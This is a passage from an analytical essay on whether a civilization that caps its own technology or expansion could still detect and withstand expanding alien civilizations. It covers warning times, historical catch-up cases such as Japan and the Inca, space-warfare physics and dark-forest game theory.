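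Both routes still depend on the assumption that civilizations like ours and expanding civilizations become common together. If almost every civilization dies or stays home for some general reason, self-indication would favor a universe full of quiet civilizations with very few expanders. Kipping sees the silence of the sky as evidence against such a crowded universe, unless something prevents most civilizations from appearing. He thinks expansion is a good candidate for what prevents them, but grants that it isn't the only one.

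We may also be alone. Mills and colleagues describe the "Rare Earth" argument that planets like ours and the evolution of animal-like life are so improbable that the Milky Way contains no other example. The hard-steps model allows this to be true of the whole observable universe. The even spacing of events in Earth's past is evidence of how many hard steps there were, but it would look the same if each step had been a thousand times harder. Kipping notes that under self-sampling, the fact that we exist in untouched space fits an empty universe about as well as a nearly full one.

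Seeing no expanders doesn't settle whether they exist either, since *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) finds that none may be visible even when they have filled much of the universe. The arrival estimates of hundreds of millions to a few billion years therefore assume that expanders exist at something like the rates these models infer. If expanders are much rarer, a civilization that stays at home may never be visited.

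## Would there be time to see them coming and lift the ceiling?

A capped civilization doesn't need to prepare for aliens now if it could see them coming and still have time to prepare. But the fifth premise of the argument against a ceiling is that nobody will be able to lift it in time. That could be true because the warning is too short or too faint, or because people see it clearly and still fail to catch up.

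### From first light to arrival

Suppose a civilization starts expanding at speed *v* from a distance *D*, and that the change is visible from the start. Light from the change leaves at the same moment as the first ships. The light reaches us after *D*/*c* and the ships after *D*/*v*, so the warning time is

W = D(1/v − 1/c)

| What is coming | Starting distance | Speed | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
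| Expansion from another galaxy | 1 billion light-years | 0.5c | 1 billion years |
| Expansion from another galaxy | 1 billion light-years | 0.9c | 111 million years |
| Expansion from another galaxy | 1 billion light-years | 0.99c | about 10 million years |
| Expansion within our galaxy | 50,000 light-years | 0.9c | about 5,600 years |
| A single projectile | 100 light-years | 0.99c | about 1 year |

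Ships travelling near the speed of light follow close behind the light from their departure. By the time we saw an expansion begin at 0.9c, its front would already have covered nine tenths of the distance to us.

The formula ignores the expansion of the universe, which would lengthen the billion-year warning by roughly a tenth. Olson (2015) accounts for this expansion in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, and starts from what we could see today. If we can see an expanding civilization now, it must have started within a certain window of time. If it had started earlier, it would have reached us by now, and if it had started later, its light would still be on the way. In a universe that didn't expand, that window would be exactly *W* long.

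The table's figures also hold only if we notice the expansion as soon as its light arrives. If we notice it later, the distance to the visible edge at that point replaces *D*. For example, if we first notice a front moving at 0.9c when it appears 10 million light-years away, we have 1.1 million years before it arrives.

An expansion may also take time to produce any visible change. Olson allows for a gap between the first probes reaching a galaxy and finishing their work there, but sets it to zero because self-copying machines should settle a galaxy quickly by cosmic standards. Any such delay at the starting point shortens the warning by the same amount. A few thousand years hardly matter for an expansion that starts a billion light-years away. Inside our own galaxy, however, a delay of 6,000 years would use up the whole warning at 0.9c, and the ships would arrive before we saw any sign of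 them.

We would have time to respond to a single projectile only if we saw it at launch or soon after. Some physicists are hopeful that we could. According to *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (2012), the effects of relativity all combine to make a ship more visible if it is heading toward Earth. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) predicts that a very fast ship would scatter the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang in a way that no known natural object does, but how far away we could detect this was still being worked out.

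Even perfect detection can't help much at extreme speeds. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider ships traveling so close to the speed of light that time on board runs 10,000 times slower than outside. They calculate that signals from such a ship would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the ship, which matches the formula for a distance of one light-year. From 100 light-years, the warning would be about 16 seconds. A civilization would have to meet such a ship with whatever it had already built, so a plan to lift the ceiling later wouldn't help.

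### "Once we can see them, it's too late"

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a blog post about Hanson's model of expanding civilizations, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the best-known argument that there would be no useful warning. He imagines a civilization expanding as a sphere at nearly the speed of light. Its light would reach us only slightly ahead of the civilization itself, leaving what he calls a "tiny cosmic window" in which we could detect it.

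His main purpose is to explain why we see nobody. His explanation is that fast expanders have already taken most of the places from which anyone could have seen them, so observers like us are unlikely to be inside the window even if such expanders are common. Hanson and colleagues use the same selection effect to estimate the expanders' speed.

Olson calculates that expanders' territory would cover on average 39 percent of the sky if they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, 3 percent at half and less than 0.1 percent at nine tenths. This assumes the abundance of expanders that best fits the date of our own arrival. The fastest expanders are the least likely to be visible now and would give the least warning. But Olson expects them to be easier to recognize, because a civilization that can build such fast ships can probably rebuild galaxies more thoroughly.

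We can use the selection effect to estimate how likely we are to be inside the window today, but not how long the window lasts for people who live through it. Ten million years is less than a thousandth of the age of the universe, but it is about a thousand times the roughly 10,000 years that Reiss and Feng say humans took to get from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes. The warning from a billion light-years away would fall below 10,000 years only if the front moved at more than 99.999 percent of the speed of light. Aaronson is more careful in the post than in its title, and writes that it would be "nearly too late" by the time we noticed.

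If there really is no expanding civilization visible yet, all of our warning time is still ahead of us, but it has no guaranteed minimum. The first light from a civilization that began expanding at 0.99c from a million light-years away could arrive tomorrow, and its ships would follow in about 10,000 years.

Hanson and colleagues estimate how long a new expanding civilization waits before it sees another. In their slower scenario, with expansion at half the speed of light, the wait is zero at the 1st, 25th and 75th percentiles. In the faster one, at three quarters of the speed of light, it is zero at the 1st and 25th percentiles and 425 million years at the 75th. A zero means that the civilization can already see another when it starts, though it may still have a very long warning. The zeros don't apply to humans, because we see no other civilization.

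Subtracting the 425 million years from the 882 million that the same scenario gives for the 75th-percentile meeting doesn't give a warning time, because the two figures may come from different simulated civilizations. The figures also describe a civilization that is itself expanding, whose outermost colonists would see the light before people who stayed at home.

The formula is a better guide for people at home. Their warning time is half the front's travel time if the front moves at half the speed of light (0.5c), and a quarter if it moves at 0.75c. At the model's typical starting distances, that is roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion years at 0.5c and about 120 million to 830 million years at 0.75c.

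But people would have to be looking. Olson finds that the nearest visible territory would typically cover about 1 percent of the sky, or the area of some 2,000 full moons, give or take a factor of ten. It would start as one altered galaxy. If the expansion began a billion light-years away and moved at 0.9c, the altered region would look about half as wide as the moon after a million years and nearly five times as wide as the moon after ten million. Finding it early would mean examining very distant galaxies, and Olson suggests many narrow, deep surveys spread over the sky. A ceiling near today's level would allow these surveys, but a much lower one might leave people without the telescopes the plan depends on.

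### Expansion that hardly shows

These warning times depend on expansion visibly changing the places it reaches. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a June 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, argues that the visible change may be very small. The paper is conceptual and contains no new data.

Ivliev starts with a civilization whose machines can mine, build and make repairs away from the home planet without constant supervision. Such a civilization could send backups of itself to other stars using very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a large solar collector in space could gather within hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years could reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If every successful probe built two or three more,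 there would be between a million and a billion backup sites within a few million years.

Ivliev expects this kind of expansion to be quiet because the probes would carry archives and genetic material, or observe living planets, and none of this requires much energy. A cautious AI would also limit how far the probes could copy themselves, for fear of losing control of them. The probes might stay inactive for long periods and rarely send signals. He doesn't think they would be undetectable, but he expects weak, local traces, such as small dormant objects on the Moon or among the asteroids, or oddities around nearby stars.

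If he is right, the warning depends on how close the probes get before anyone notices them. A probe that leaves a star 100 light-years away at 1 percent of the speed of light gives 9,900 years of warning if people detect its launch. If they first notice it one light-day away, nearly six times as far as Neptune, they have 99 days. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would have nine days. A dormant probe might already be in the solar system, in which case the only warning is the time between its discovery and whatever it does next.

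Quiet expanders would probably be less dangerous, though, because on Ivliev's account they take little and may leave living worlds alone. A civilization under a ceiling has more to fear from quiet expanders that later change their minds, since their machines would already be in place. Ivliev also thinks that old, quiet civilizations probably never arose where they could reach us, because they would have left some trace here. His argument makes a quiet arrival from an old civilization in our galaxy unlikely, but the evidence is thin, since nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly for small artifacts.

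If expanders change galaxies in subtle ways that astronomers haven't learned to recognize, the empty sky is not evidence that expanders are fast. Hanson and colleagues suggest searching for faint circular borders between altered and unaltered regions. Slow expansion would give a long warning. Expanders that started a billion light-years away and spread at a tenth of the speed of light would reach us 9 billion years after their light did. But at that speed, almost every new civilization in Hanson and colleagues' simulations can already see another when it starts. Some of our warning time could therefore have passed already, with the evidence unrecognized in astronomical data.

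### Could people catch up?

Once astronomers recognized an approaching front, a capped civilization would need technology that it had forbidden. It might have sealed away working designs for some of that technology when it imposed the ceiling. People would then have to read, build and test them, which might take only decades.

A ceiling that forbids a dangerous line of research also forbids whatever that research would have led to, so no archive would contain that knowledge, and people would have to start the research when the warning came. Nobody knows how long this would take, but there are two rough figures. Going from hunting and gathering to Voyager took 10,000 years, and Aaronson finds it plausible that a civilization serious about spreading would approach the limits set by physics within about ten million years. Even if catching up took ten million years, 111 million years of warning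 would be ample, and the ten million years at 0.99c would be barely enough. The 5,600 years for an expansion within our galaxy would be far too short by that measure, though perhaps enough for a civilization that started from today's level and learned quickly.

Skills can lapse even when the documents survive, because written instructions leave out much of what practitioners know. American weapons makers stopped producing a classified warhead material called Fogbank around 1989 and needed it again less than two decades later, in the 2000s. By then they had few records and most of the experienced staff had left, and relearning how to make it took years. After a thousand years under a ceiling, nobody alive would have practiced anything above it, unless a guardian had kept using forbidden technology.

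Japan is the most encouraging example of a country that caught up. In the 1630s its military government, the shogunate, forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, banned large ocean-going ships and expelled the Portuguese. It allowed only limited foreign trade, including with the Dutch at Nagasaki. This seclusion had lasted a little over two centuries, about as long as the term Goertzel proposes for his AI Nanny, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853. The shogunate lifted its ban on large ships within months, and the new government that took power in 1868 sent students abroad and hired foreign engineers. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, 52 years after Perry arrived.

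Every expansion in the table would leave plenty of time if 52 years were typical, but Japan could buy and copy what the newcomers had. All six battleships it had at the start of the war against Russia came from British shipyards, and investors in London and New York lent it much of the money for the war. The industrial powers were competing for customers and allies, and Britain had allied with Japan in 1902. A civilization in the path of a single expanding front would have nobody to buy from.

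Japan also had a fairly small gap to close. Its scholars had been reading Dutch books on medicine, astronomy and gunnery for generations, and the steam warships that alarmed them had been invented a few decades earlier. Astronomers watching a distant expansion would learn that certain feats of engineering were possible, and perhaps get some hints about how to achieve them. That would help, but much less than having a working ship that engineers could take apart.

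The Inca had forty years of contact with better technology, nearly as long as Japan, but they were already under attack and failed to catch up. Francisco Pizarro captured their ruler, Atahualpa, in 1532. Four years later, rebels under Manco Inca besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco and learned to use captured horses and weapons. But they had no supplier of guns and no industry to make them, and epidemics were killing much of the population. The Spaniards took the last Inca stronghold, Vilcabamba, in 1572.

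The Inca are the closer parallel once a front has arrived. Neither case is much of a guide to the time before that, because no society on Earth has had a million years to prepare. I would put more weight on the length of the intergalactic warnings than on either example.

### Would they agree to lift it?

A civilization with time to catch up would still have to decide to lift the ceiling. Hanson worried that people would grow used to the long reflection and that a small group could then veto its end. He also thinks such a regime would have to control much of ordinary life, because small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing that for centuries would take far more control than banning a few dangerous weapons.

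A ceiling on a short list of technologies would control less than that, so people might grow less attached to it, but the veto would work just as well. Astronomers who could point to an approaching front would have a far better case for change than earlier reformers, but if the warning were very long, people would have little reason to hurry. The generation that lifted the ceiling would accept the dangers it was meant to prevent, for the benefit of people who may live a hundred million years later. Each generation could reasonably decide to leave that risk to a later one.

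A government may not act even on a short and specific warning. In 1844, after Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War, the Dutch king wrote to the shogunate urging it to open Japan, but the shogunate declined. In 1852 the Dutch at Nagasaki reported that an American squadron was on its way, and officials did little to prepare. They lifted the ban on large ships only after the squadron had arrived under Commodore Perry.

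The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, kept their centuries-old law against killing even after armed newcomers landed. They traced the law to an ancestor named Nunuku. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived in two groups, armed with guns. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, met in council. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders held that the law still bound them, and the council decided to offer peace. The newcomers killed some of the Moriori and enslaved the rest, and only about a hundred Moriori were left by the early 1860s. Their law restricted violence rather than technology, and fighting might not have saved them, but the council knew that strangers with guns had landed and had the power to set the law aside.

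The designers of a ceiling could try to stop a small group from keeping it in place forever by making it expire at fixed intervals unless a large majority renewed it. But the same small group could then end the ceiling by blocking renewal, and release whatever it was holding back. That might be a bad trade, because on the estimates above the aliens are probably hundreds of millions of years away, while the dangerous inventions might be only decades away.

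Another option is to have the guardian watch the sky and lift the ceiling itself when it finds good evidence of an expansion. Its designers would have to decide in advance what counts as good evidence, which is difficult. As Olson notes, a civilization that surrounded its stars with solar collectors would dim their visible light and add infrared, while one that drew its power from tiny artificial black holes might leave the visible light unchanged. A guardian that looked only for signs of solar collectors could miss a civilization powered by black holes. If it accepted weak evidence, it might lift the ceiling because of an unfamiliar natural process, or a sighting faked by people who wanted the ceiling gone.

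If an expansion were coming from another galaxy, the guardian could demand strong evidence before lifting the ceiling. Taking 10,000 years to check a signal would use less than a hundredth of a percent of a 111-million-year warning. That delay would be fatal if the expansion had started inside our galaxy, so the standard of proof would have to depend on distance. The guardian could also lift the ceiling in stages, beginning with better telescopes and with research far from Earth, where an accident would do less harm. People would then get some practice at working above the old limit, and could stop if the first steps went badly. A permanent ceiling would prevent this kind of careful lifting, however long the warning.

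## Would better technology protect a civilization that stayed at home?

Lifting a ceiling in time would help only if the technology above it could keep people safe. People may still be able to match the abilities of a civilization that began expanding hundreds of millions of years ago, because a head start matters less once there is little left to invent.

### Can a late starter draw level?

Physics limits what any technology can do. Nothing travels faster than light, and a kilogram of matter contains a fixed amount of energy. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that a technologically mature civilization can perform and automate every activity we observe in nature, and can turn mass freely into energy. Such a civilization has little room to improve. Suppose it takes ten million years to reach maturity, and one civilization started a hundred million years before another that is starting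 now. The older one has been close to the limit for 90 million years, and the younger one will match it in ten million years if it keeps developing its technology.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson relies on such limits to describe our descendants a million years from now. He assumes that technology will have almost stopped improving by then and that nearly everyone will have it. The slowdown is plausible because the economy can't keep growing at its current rate for that long. By his figures, it doubles every 15 years, which would multiply it in only 4,000 years by about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

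Hanson claims only that his whole set of assumptions has at least a 5 percent chance of fitting at least 5 percent of our descendants. He sounds surer about the limits themselves. In his essay *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), collected in *Our Future*, he writes that expanding civilizations would probably come close to the maximum after a few million years.

A backward civilization can also change a great deal while a ship is on its way, and one that looked harmless at departure could be formidable by the time the ship arrives. Reiss and Feng point out that the whole history of human civilization would pass in less than a year aboard a ship heading for Earth with its clocks slowed by a factor of 10,000.

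If Hanson is right about the timing, an uncapped humanity would reach the limits of technology long before an expanding civilization was likely to arrive, while a humanity under a permanent ceiling would never reach them. There are two reasons to doubt this. The colonists in Hanson's 2008 essay all come from Earth and can copy one another, but civilizations with separate origins must each find the limits on their own. The last discoveries might also need experiments too large for one planetary system, in which case a ban on expansion would also cap technology.

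### One star against ten trillion

Even with the same technology, a civilization that stayed at home would be far weaker than one that had spread, because it would have only one star. Each expander eventually holds 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Hanson and colleagues put the average galaxy in their count at about 100 million stars (the Milky Way has 100 billion), so each expander would hold between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ stars.

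Military theorists have a simple way to trade numbers against quality. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) uses it to decide who wins when one civilization tries to settle a planet that another already occupies. Two armies of size *R* and *G* shoot at each other, and each loses members in proportion to the size and effectiveness of the other:

dR/dt = −gG  and  dG/dt = −rR

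Here *r* and *g* measure how many enemies one member of each army can kill in a given time, which depends on technology. The quantity rR² − gG² stays constant during the fight, so army *R* wins if rR² is larger than gG² at the start. An army's strength is therefore proportional to its members' effectiveness and to the square of their number. If both sides are equally effective, an army that outnumbers its opponent two to one wins with about 87 percent of its force left. An army outnumbered 10,000 to one would need members 100 million times as effective to match its opponent, which is impossible if the opponent is already near the limits of physics.

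The model assumes that everyone can reach everyone else, which its makers admit is a simplification. Over interstellar distances, this greatly exaggerates an expander's strength, because most of its stars are too far away to matter. In *An Alien War Nightmare*, Hanson expects the side with more military resources near the point of conflict to win, and he suspects that moving large forces at more than about 2 percent of the speed of light would consume ruinous amounts of resources. At that speed, reinforcements need 5,000 years to cover 100 light-years and about five million to cross the Milky Way.

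So the home system would first face whoever held the nearby stars. If humans had left the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years empty, the newcomers could take them all and outnumber humanity's single system 10,000 to one before any help arrived from the rest of the galaxy.

On numbers alone, a permanent ban on expansion is more dangerous than a cap on technology, because a backward civilization with a billion stars would at least be hard to wipe out. The comparison is less clear if the rules can change, since a mature civilization could start expanding as soon as it was allowed to, while a backward one would first need years of research to catch up.

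### How quickly the gap opens

A low cap on technology also prevents fast expansion, because the machines that would make expansion easy are among those a guardian is most likely to forbid. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what a civilization somewhat more advanced than ours would need to settle every galaxy it can reach. Its plan relies on self-copying machines and AI good enough to run them.

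The plan starts with a square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, launch the material into orbit around the sun, and turn it into more solar collectors there. These send back power for more mining, so growth is exponential, and the machines completely dismantle Mercury in 31 years. The collectors then power launchers that fire small probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds whatever is needed next from local material.

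In the most energy-intensive of their cases, fusion-powered probes leave at 80 percent of the speed of light for some 760 million galaxies, two probes to each. Launching them all takes about six hours of the sun's output, assuming each replicator weighs 30 grams. If that is far too optimistic and each weighs 500 tonnes, the launches take 11,400 years of the sun's output, which is still a very short time in the history of a galaxy.

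The estimate depends on building a 30-gram replicator and dismantling a planet, and nobody has done either. But the 500-tonne version, based on a 1980 design, shows that the estimate leaves a lot of room for error. A civilization free to build such machines could spread from one star across a whole galaxy in well under a million years. Without that freedom, it may still spread in much slower ships, and Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that filling the galaxy's disk this way would take 50 million to a billion years.

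A guardian that lifted the technological ceiling but kept the ban on expansion would waste most of the chance to prepare for an approaching front. After ten million years of catching up in technology, people would still have only one star. With 111 million years of warning, they would also have time to fill the Milky Way before the front reached it, if they were allowed to expand.

Sandberg considers two mature groups racing for the same territory. If they start from the same place at the same time, the group with more resources wins everything, because it can send the same probes to the same targets and use its surplus to make them faster. The smaller group could send fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, but the larger one can do the same if it finds out. Dust and radiation limit how fast any probe can go, and once both groups reach that limit, chance decides who wins.

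A group that first takes nearby resources can reach a distant destination before a richer group that doesn't. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends a probe to a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83c, and it arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55c, so a direct launch would take about 360 years. But if the rival first spends some years settling nearby stars and then puts their combined energy into one launch, its probe can arrive after 214 years. Settling neighboring stars makes everything farther away easier to reach, and a civilization that stays at home leaves those stars for others to take.

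A short delay does much less harm. Over a distance *L*, a ship that leaves *d* years late at speed *v₂* still overtakes one that left on time at a lower speed *v₁*, provided that

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Suppose a rival launches a ship at half the speed of light toward a star 50,000 light-years away, and humanity launches from the same distance 200 years later, after waiting out a technological ceiling. Humanity's ship arrives first if it travels faster than about 0.501c. The delay therefore doesn't put humanity behind if its later ships are even slightly faster, but the ceiling gives it no advantage unless somebody improves the ships after it ends.

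### What a projectile could do

Territory and industry matter less if an attacker can destroy a civilization from far away. The simplest long-range weapon is a heavy object moving very fast. For a mass *m* at speed *v*, the energy of motion is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At nine tenths of the speed of light, γ is 2.29, so one kilogram has a kinetic energy of 1.29 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules. That equals 28 megatons of TNT, more than half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

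By a common estimate, the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released around 100 million megatons of energy. About 3,600 tonnes moving at 0.9c would carry the same energy, although it might not do the same kind of damage. The solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could supply that much energy in less than a hundredth of a second, even after the losses they allow for. A mature neighbor would therefore have enough energy to destroy the surface of a planet many times over.

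A civilization that lives only on Earth would be very hard to defend, because Earth can't dodge and astronomers can already predict where it will be centuries from now. A civilization with better technology could spread out without leaving its planetary system. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics critique, lists dispersal into billions of small habitats on randomized orbits among the possible defenses. Each habitat would be worth little to an attacker and could keep changing course.

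Changing course works better the farther away the attacker is. An attacker 100 light-years away sees a habitat as it was a century ago, and a projectile at 0.9c takes another 111 years to arrive. If the habitat changed its speed by one meter per second soon after the light left, it could be almost seven million kilometers from where the attacker expected it, or 17 times the distance to the moon. Laser beams cannot correct for this. Projectiles that steer near the end of their flight are harder to escape, but they have very little time to turn.

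Hiding is less useful, because habitats give off heat and a civilization that takes every star it reaches will find whoever lives there, even if it isn't looking for them. Hiding can protect some parts of a dispersed civilization from a distant attacker, but it can't stop settlers from coming to the sun.

Interception looks more promising in terms of energy, but it leaves the defender little time. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains in a discussion of space war that a defender needs to push a projectile only slightly off course, which takes vastly less energy than launching it. The anonymous critique allows about 4,000 seconds to deflect a projectile at 0.9c that is one light-hour away, but that is the projectile's entire flight time. A defender at the target would first see it only 400 seconds before impact.

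A laser fired at once would meet the projectile about 190 seconds later. The projectile would then be 210 seconds from Earth and would have to move sideways at about 30 kilometers per second to miss. That sideways motion would have only about a hundred-millionth of the projectile's energy. A real laser would waste most of its power, but the energy needed is small enough to allow for that. Finding a small, cold object in time is harder, but sensors a light-year from the sun would give about 40 days of warning at this speed.

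Scattering dust in a projectile's path is another possible defense. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that hitting a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram at 0.99c would destroy even a probe tough enough to survive a hand grenade. The defender would have to scatter the dust far from home, because the fragments would keep coming at nearly the same speed.

All of these defenses need technology well beyond today's, so a low ceiling would rule them out unless the guardian built them itself. But they don't make up for a large difference in resources. If stopping a projectile takes a thousandth of the energy needed to launch it, and the attacker has 10,000 times as much energy as the defender, the attacker can launch ten times as many projectiles as the defender can stop.

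### Defenders with empty space around them

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, makes the most detailed recent case that defenders would have the advantage. Millidge imagines a war between two mature civilizations, one holding the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. He concludes that an attacker would need far more mass and energy than a defender, and would almost certainly fail to wipe out a prepared defender. The war could last millions or even billions of years and consume more resources than the captured galaxy was worth.

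Part of Millidge's case is that invaders have to slow down. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), he explains that ships must carry braking fuel and point their exhaust at the enemy while they burn it. The burn might last thousands of years and would be visible across the target galaxy. Braking by magnetic drag would also give the ships away.

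The fuel problem depends heavily on the engine. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket needs a launch mass about 450,000 times its payload to stop from 0.8c, so a 1,000-tonne warship would require a launch mass of 450 million tonnes. With antimatter, the ratio is about seven to one. A mature attacker would presumably use antimatter, and the fuel requirement would then be inconvenient but not prohibitive.

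The larger problem is that Millidge's defender already owns its galaxy, so an invader has nowhere to land and build. A civilization that stayed at home would leave thousands of undefended systems within 100 light-years. Instead of a fleet that could fight on arrival, invaders could send a few replicators to an empty system, spend centuries turning it into an industrial base, and attack from there with whatever they had made. The arriving ships would be small and therefore hard to see as they slowed down, and the defender would not have the distance that protects the Milky Way from Andromeda.

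Hanson also gives defenders the advantage in his 2008 essay, where the first colonists in a system can hold it indefinitely. Invasion takes more resources than the system is worth, and long-range weapons can destroy the system but not capture it. This is closer to the position of a civilization with one star. But Hanson assumes from the start that invasion takes this many resources and that both sides have equal technology, and he pictures the invaders as small seeds arriving after a long, resource-intensive trip. In a later essay, he allows for large forces that gather at a border, and a civilization with one star could face such forces from any direction.

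A mature defender could also make its system worthless to an invader. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing another civilization's resources, because a species that can turn matter into energy can burn everything before the invader gets it. This would discourage an invader who wanted only the material. But the threat is less believable from a civilization that would be destroying its only home than from one that would lose one system out of a million. As Sandberg says, the threat also fails against an invader with other goals, such as removing a future rival.

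Some writers think conflict in space favors the attacker. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that it rewards the side that seizes the initiative, and that defense there means immediate counterattack rather than fortification. He is writing about rivalry between states, so his argument is of little use for understanding wars between galaxies. The anonymous critique of Millidge finds mistakes in several of his steps but concedes that his main conclusion may survive. One mistake is a plan to shelter habitats behind a giant black hole, which would focus an attacker's light instead of blocking it. Millidge is probably right about equals who have both filled their space, but his conclusion can't be extended to a civilization with one star.

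A civilization that stayed at home might still survive because nobody wanted to destroy it. In *Non-Grabby Legacies* (2021), also in *Our Future*, Hanson suggests that expanding aliens would give up a lot to preserve a quiet civilization that had lasted until they came, because they would probably not have met another expander yet and would want to learn what others might be like. Leaving it one star out of 10¹³ would be a small sacrifice. But he adds that better technology might give them less pleasant ways to get the information. This kind of safety depends on what the visitors want, so a capped civilization could have it as easily as a mature one.

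Expanding into space has dangers too. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a philosophy blog, discusses an article by Phil Torres, who thinks that colonizing space would probably lead to catastrophic wars and that delay is therefore "immensely desirable." If he is right, a ban on expansion makes us safer from our own descendants but weaker against alien civilizations. The case for expansion is stronger the more confident we are that aliens are coming.

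### When the ceiling decides the outcome

If an ancient, hostile civilization in our own galaxy attacked within the next few thousand years, humanity would probably lose with or without a technological ceiling, because people would not have had time to catch up. An uncapped humanity might catch up if the attack came millions of years later, but a neighbor that has left Earth alone for a hundred million years may have no wish to attack it.

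If the expanding civilization is far away, humanity without a technological ceiling would have plenty of time to expand too. By the time they met, both civilizations could be mature and have comparable territory, so the defender's advantage should hold at their border. A 200-year ceiling would make no noticeable difference, but a permanent one would prevent humanity from ever reaching that position.

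A short ceiling would matter most against a rival of nearly the same age. At today's rate of growth, 200 years would multiply an economy by about 10,000, so a pause that long could be decisive if the rival were close enough to arrive before humanity caught up. But such a rival is very unlikely. If two civilizations each appear at a random time within the same billion years, the chance that they appear within 10,000 years of each other is about one in 50,000.

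The verdicts in this table are analysis, inferred from the estimates above, and they assume that the other civilization is hostile.

| Case | Permanent low ceiling | No ceiling, but stays at home | No ceiling, and expands | Does the ceiling decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and ancient neighbor that attacks soon | Loses | Loses | Probably loses | No |
| Distant expander | Loses | Equal in technology, badly outnumbered, probably loses | Can probably hold its territory | Yes, if it is permanent and people would otherwise have expanded |
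| Rival of similar age | Falls behind and loses | Even at first, then outnumbered | Roughly even | Yes, and even a few centuries could matter if the rival is close |

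## Would a ceiling make a first strike less likely or more likely?

An alien civilization with no interest in Earth's territory may still decide to destroy the people on Earth first if it thinks they might one day destroy it. A technological ceiling would make them less of a future threat, which weakens the reason to strike, but it would also make them less able to hit back, which makes striking less risky.

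### The dark forest argument

The best-known case for striking first comes from a novel, *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second book in a trilogy by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Every civilization puts its own survival first.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the universe contains a fixed amount of matter.
3. No civilization can verify another's intentions, because messages take years to arrive and may be lies.
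4. Any civilization may suddenly leap ahead in technology, so one that is weak when somebody finds it may soon be dangerous.

Liu compares civilizations to armed hunters creeping through a dark forest. If a hunter finds anyone else, he shoots, because he can't tell a friend from an enemy and waiting to find out is too dangerous.

A ceiling matters mainly for the fourth claim. If sudden leaps were impossible, a strong civilization could watch a weak neighbor for as long as it liked and attack only if the neighbor became dangerous.

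The first two claims, which the novel treats as axioms, don't lead to this conclusion on their own. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) has to add several conditions from the novel before silence and first strikes become rational. Even someone who accepts all four claims may not favor a first strike. Naudé takes his account of the third and fourth claims from a 2015 paper by Chao Yu. But in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) quotes Yu as saying that a civilization that discovers another should reduce contact with it rather than destroy it, because a more advanced civilization might see the attack.

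### Two game trees

Naudé models the argument as two small games, adapted from Yasser (2020), in which two players take turns. A civilization that is destroyed loses *L*, and its destroyer gains *g*. Every other outcome is worth zero.

In the broadcasting game, Earth doesn't know that aliens live near Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the sun. Earth can broadcast a signal or stay silent. If it broadcasts, the aliens can reply, ignore the signal or strike. They gain *g* by striking and nothing by replying or ignoring the signal, so they would strike, and Earth does best to stay silent.

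The striking game starts after the aliens receive a signal. They can strike at once and gain *g*. If they wait, Earth can either strike them and gain *g* or do nothing and gain zero, so Earth would strike. The aliens expect to lose *L* by waiting and therefore strike first.

Both results depend on a strike having a positive payoff. In these games, an attacker loses nothing by striking, the strike doesn't reveal where it came from, and nobody is left able to hit back. Naudé writes that a civilization would hesitate to strike if doing so might reveal its location, but he leaves this risk out of the payoffs.

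Suppose a strike reduces the striker's payoff by *c*, which could reflect the resources used on the weapon, moral reluctance and the risk of exposure. Striking is then worth *g* − *c*. If *c* is larger than *g*, both results reverse. In the broadcasting game, the aliens would rather reply or ignore the signal, so Earth can broadcast safely. In the striking game, Earth would do nothing on its turn. The aliens know this, so they expect zero from waiting and a loss from striking, and they leave Earth alone.

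Even a small cost might be enough, because *g* seems to count the same benefit twice. Naudé describes *g* as the value of preventing a possible future hostile act by Earth, but the striking game already includes that act and subtracts *L* from the aliens' payoff for it. Without *g*, any cost would stop Earth from striking, and the aliens would have nothing to fear.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because real aliens wouldn't know Earth's payoffs. If they thought Earth had a probability *p* of destroying them, their expected loss from waiting would be *pL*. Since *L* is the loss of everything they have, even a small *p* could justify a strike if striking didn't put them at similar risk. If a strike could also lead to their own destruction, they would have to compare the risk of attacking Earth with the risk of leaving it alone.

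### Survivors and witnesses

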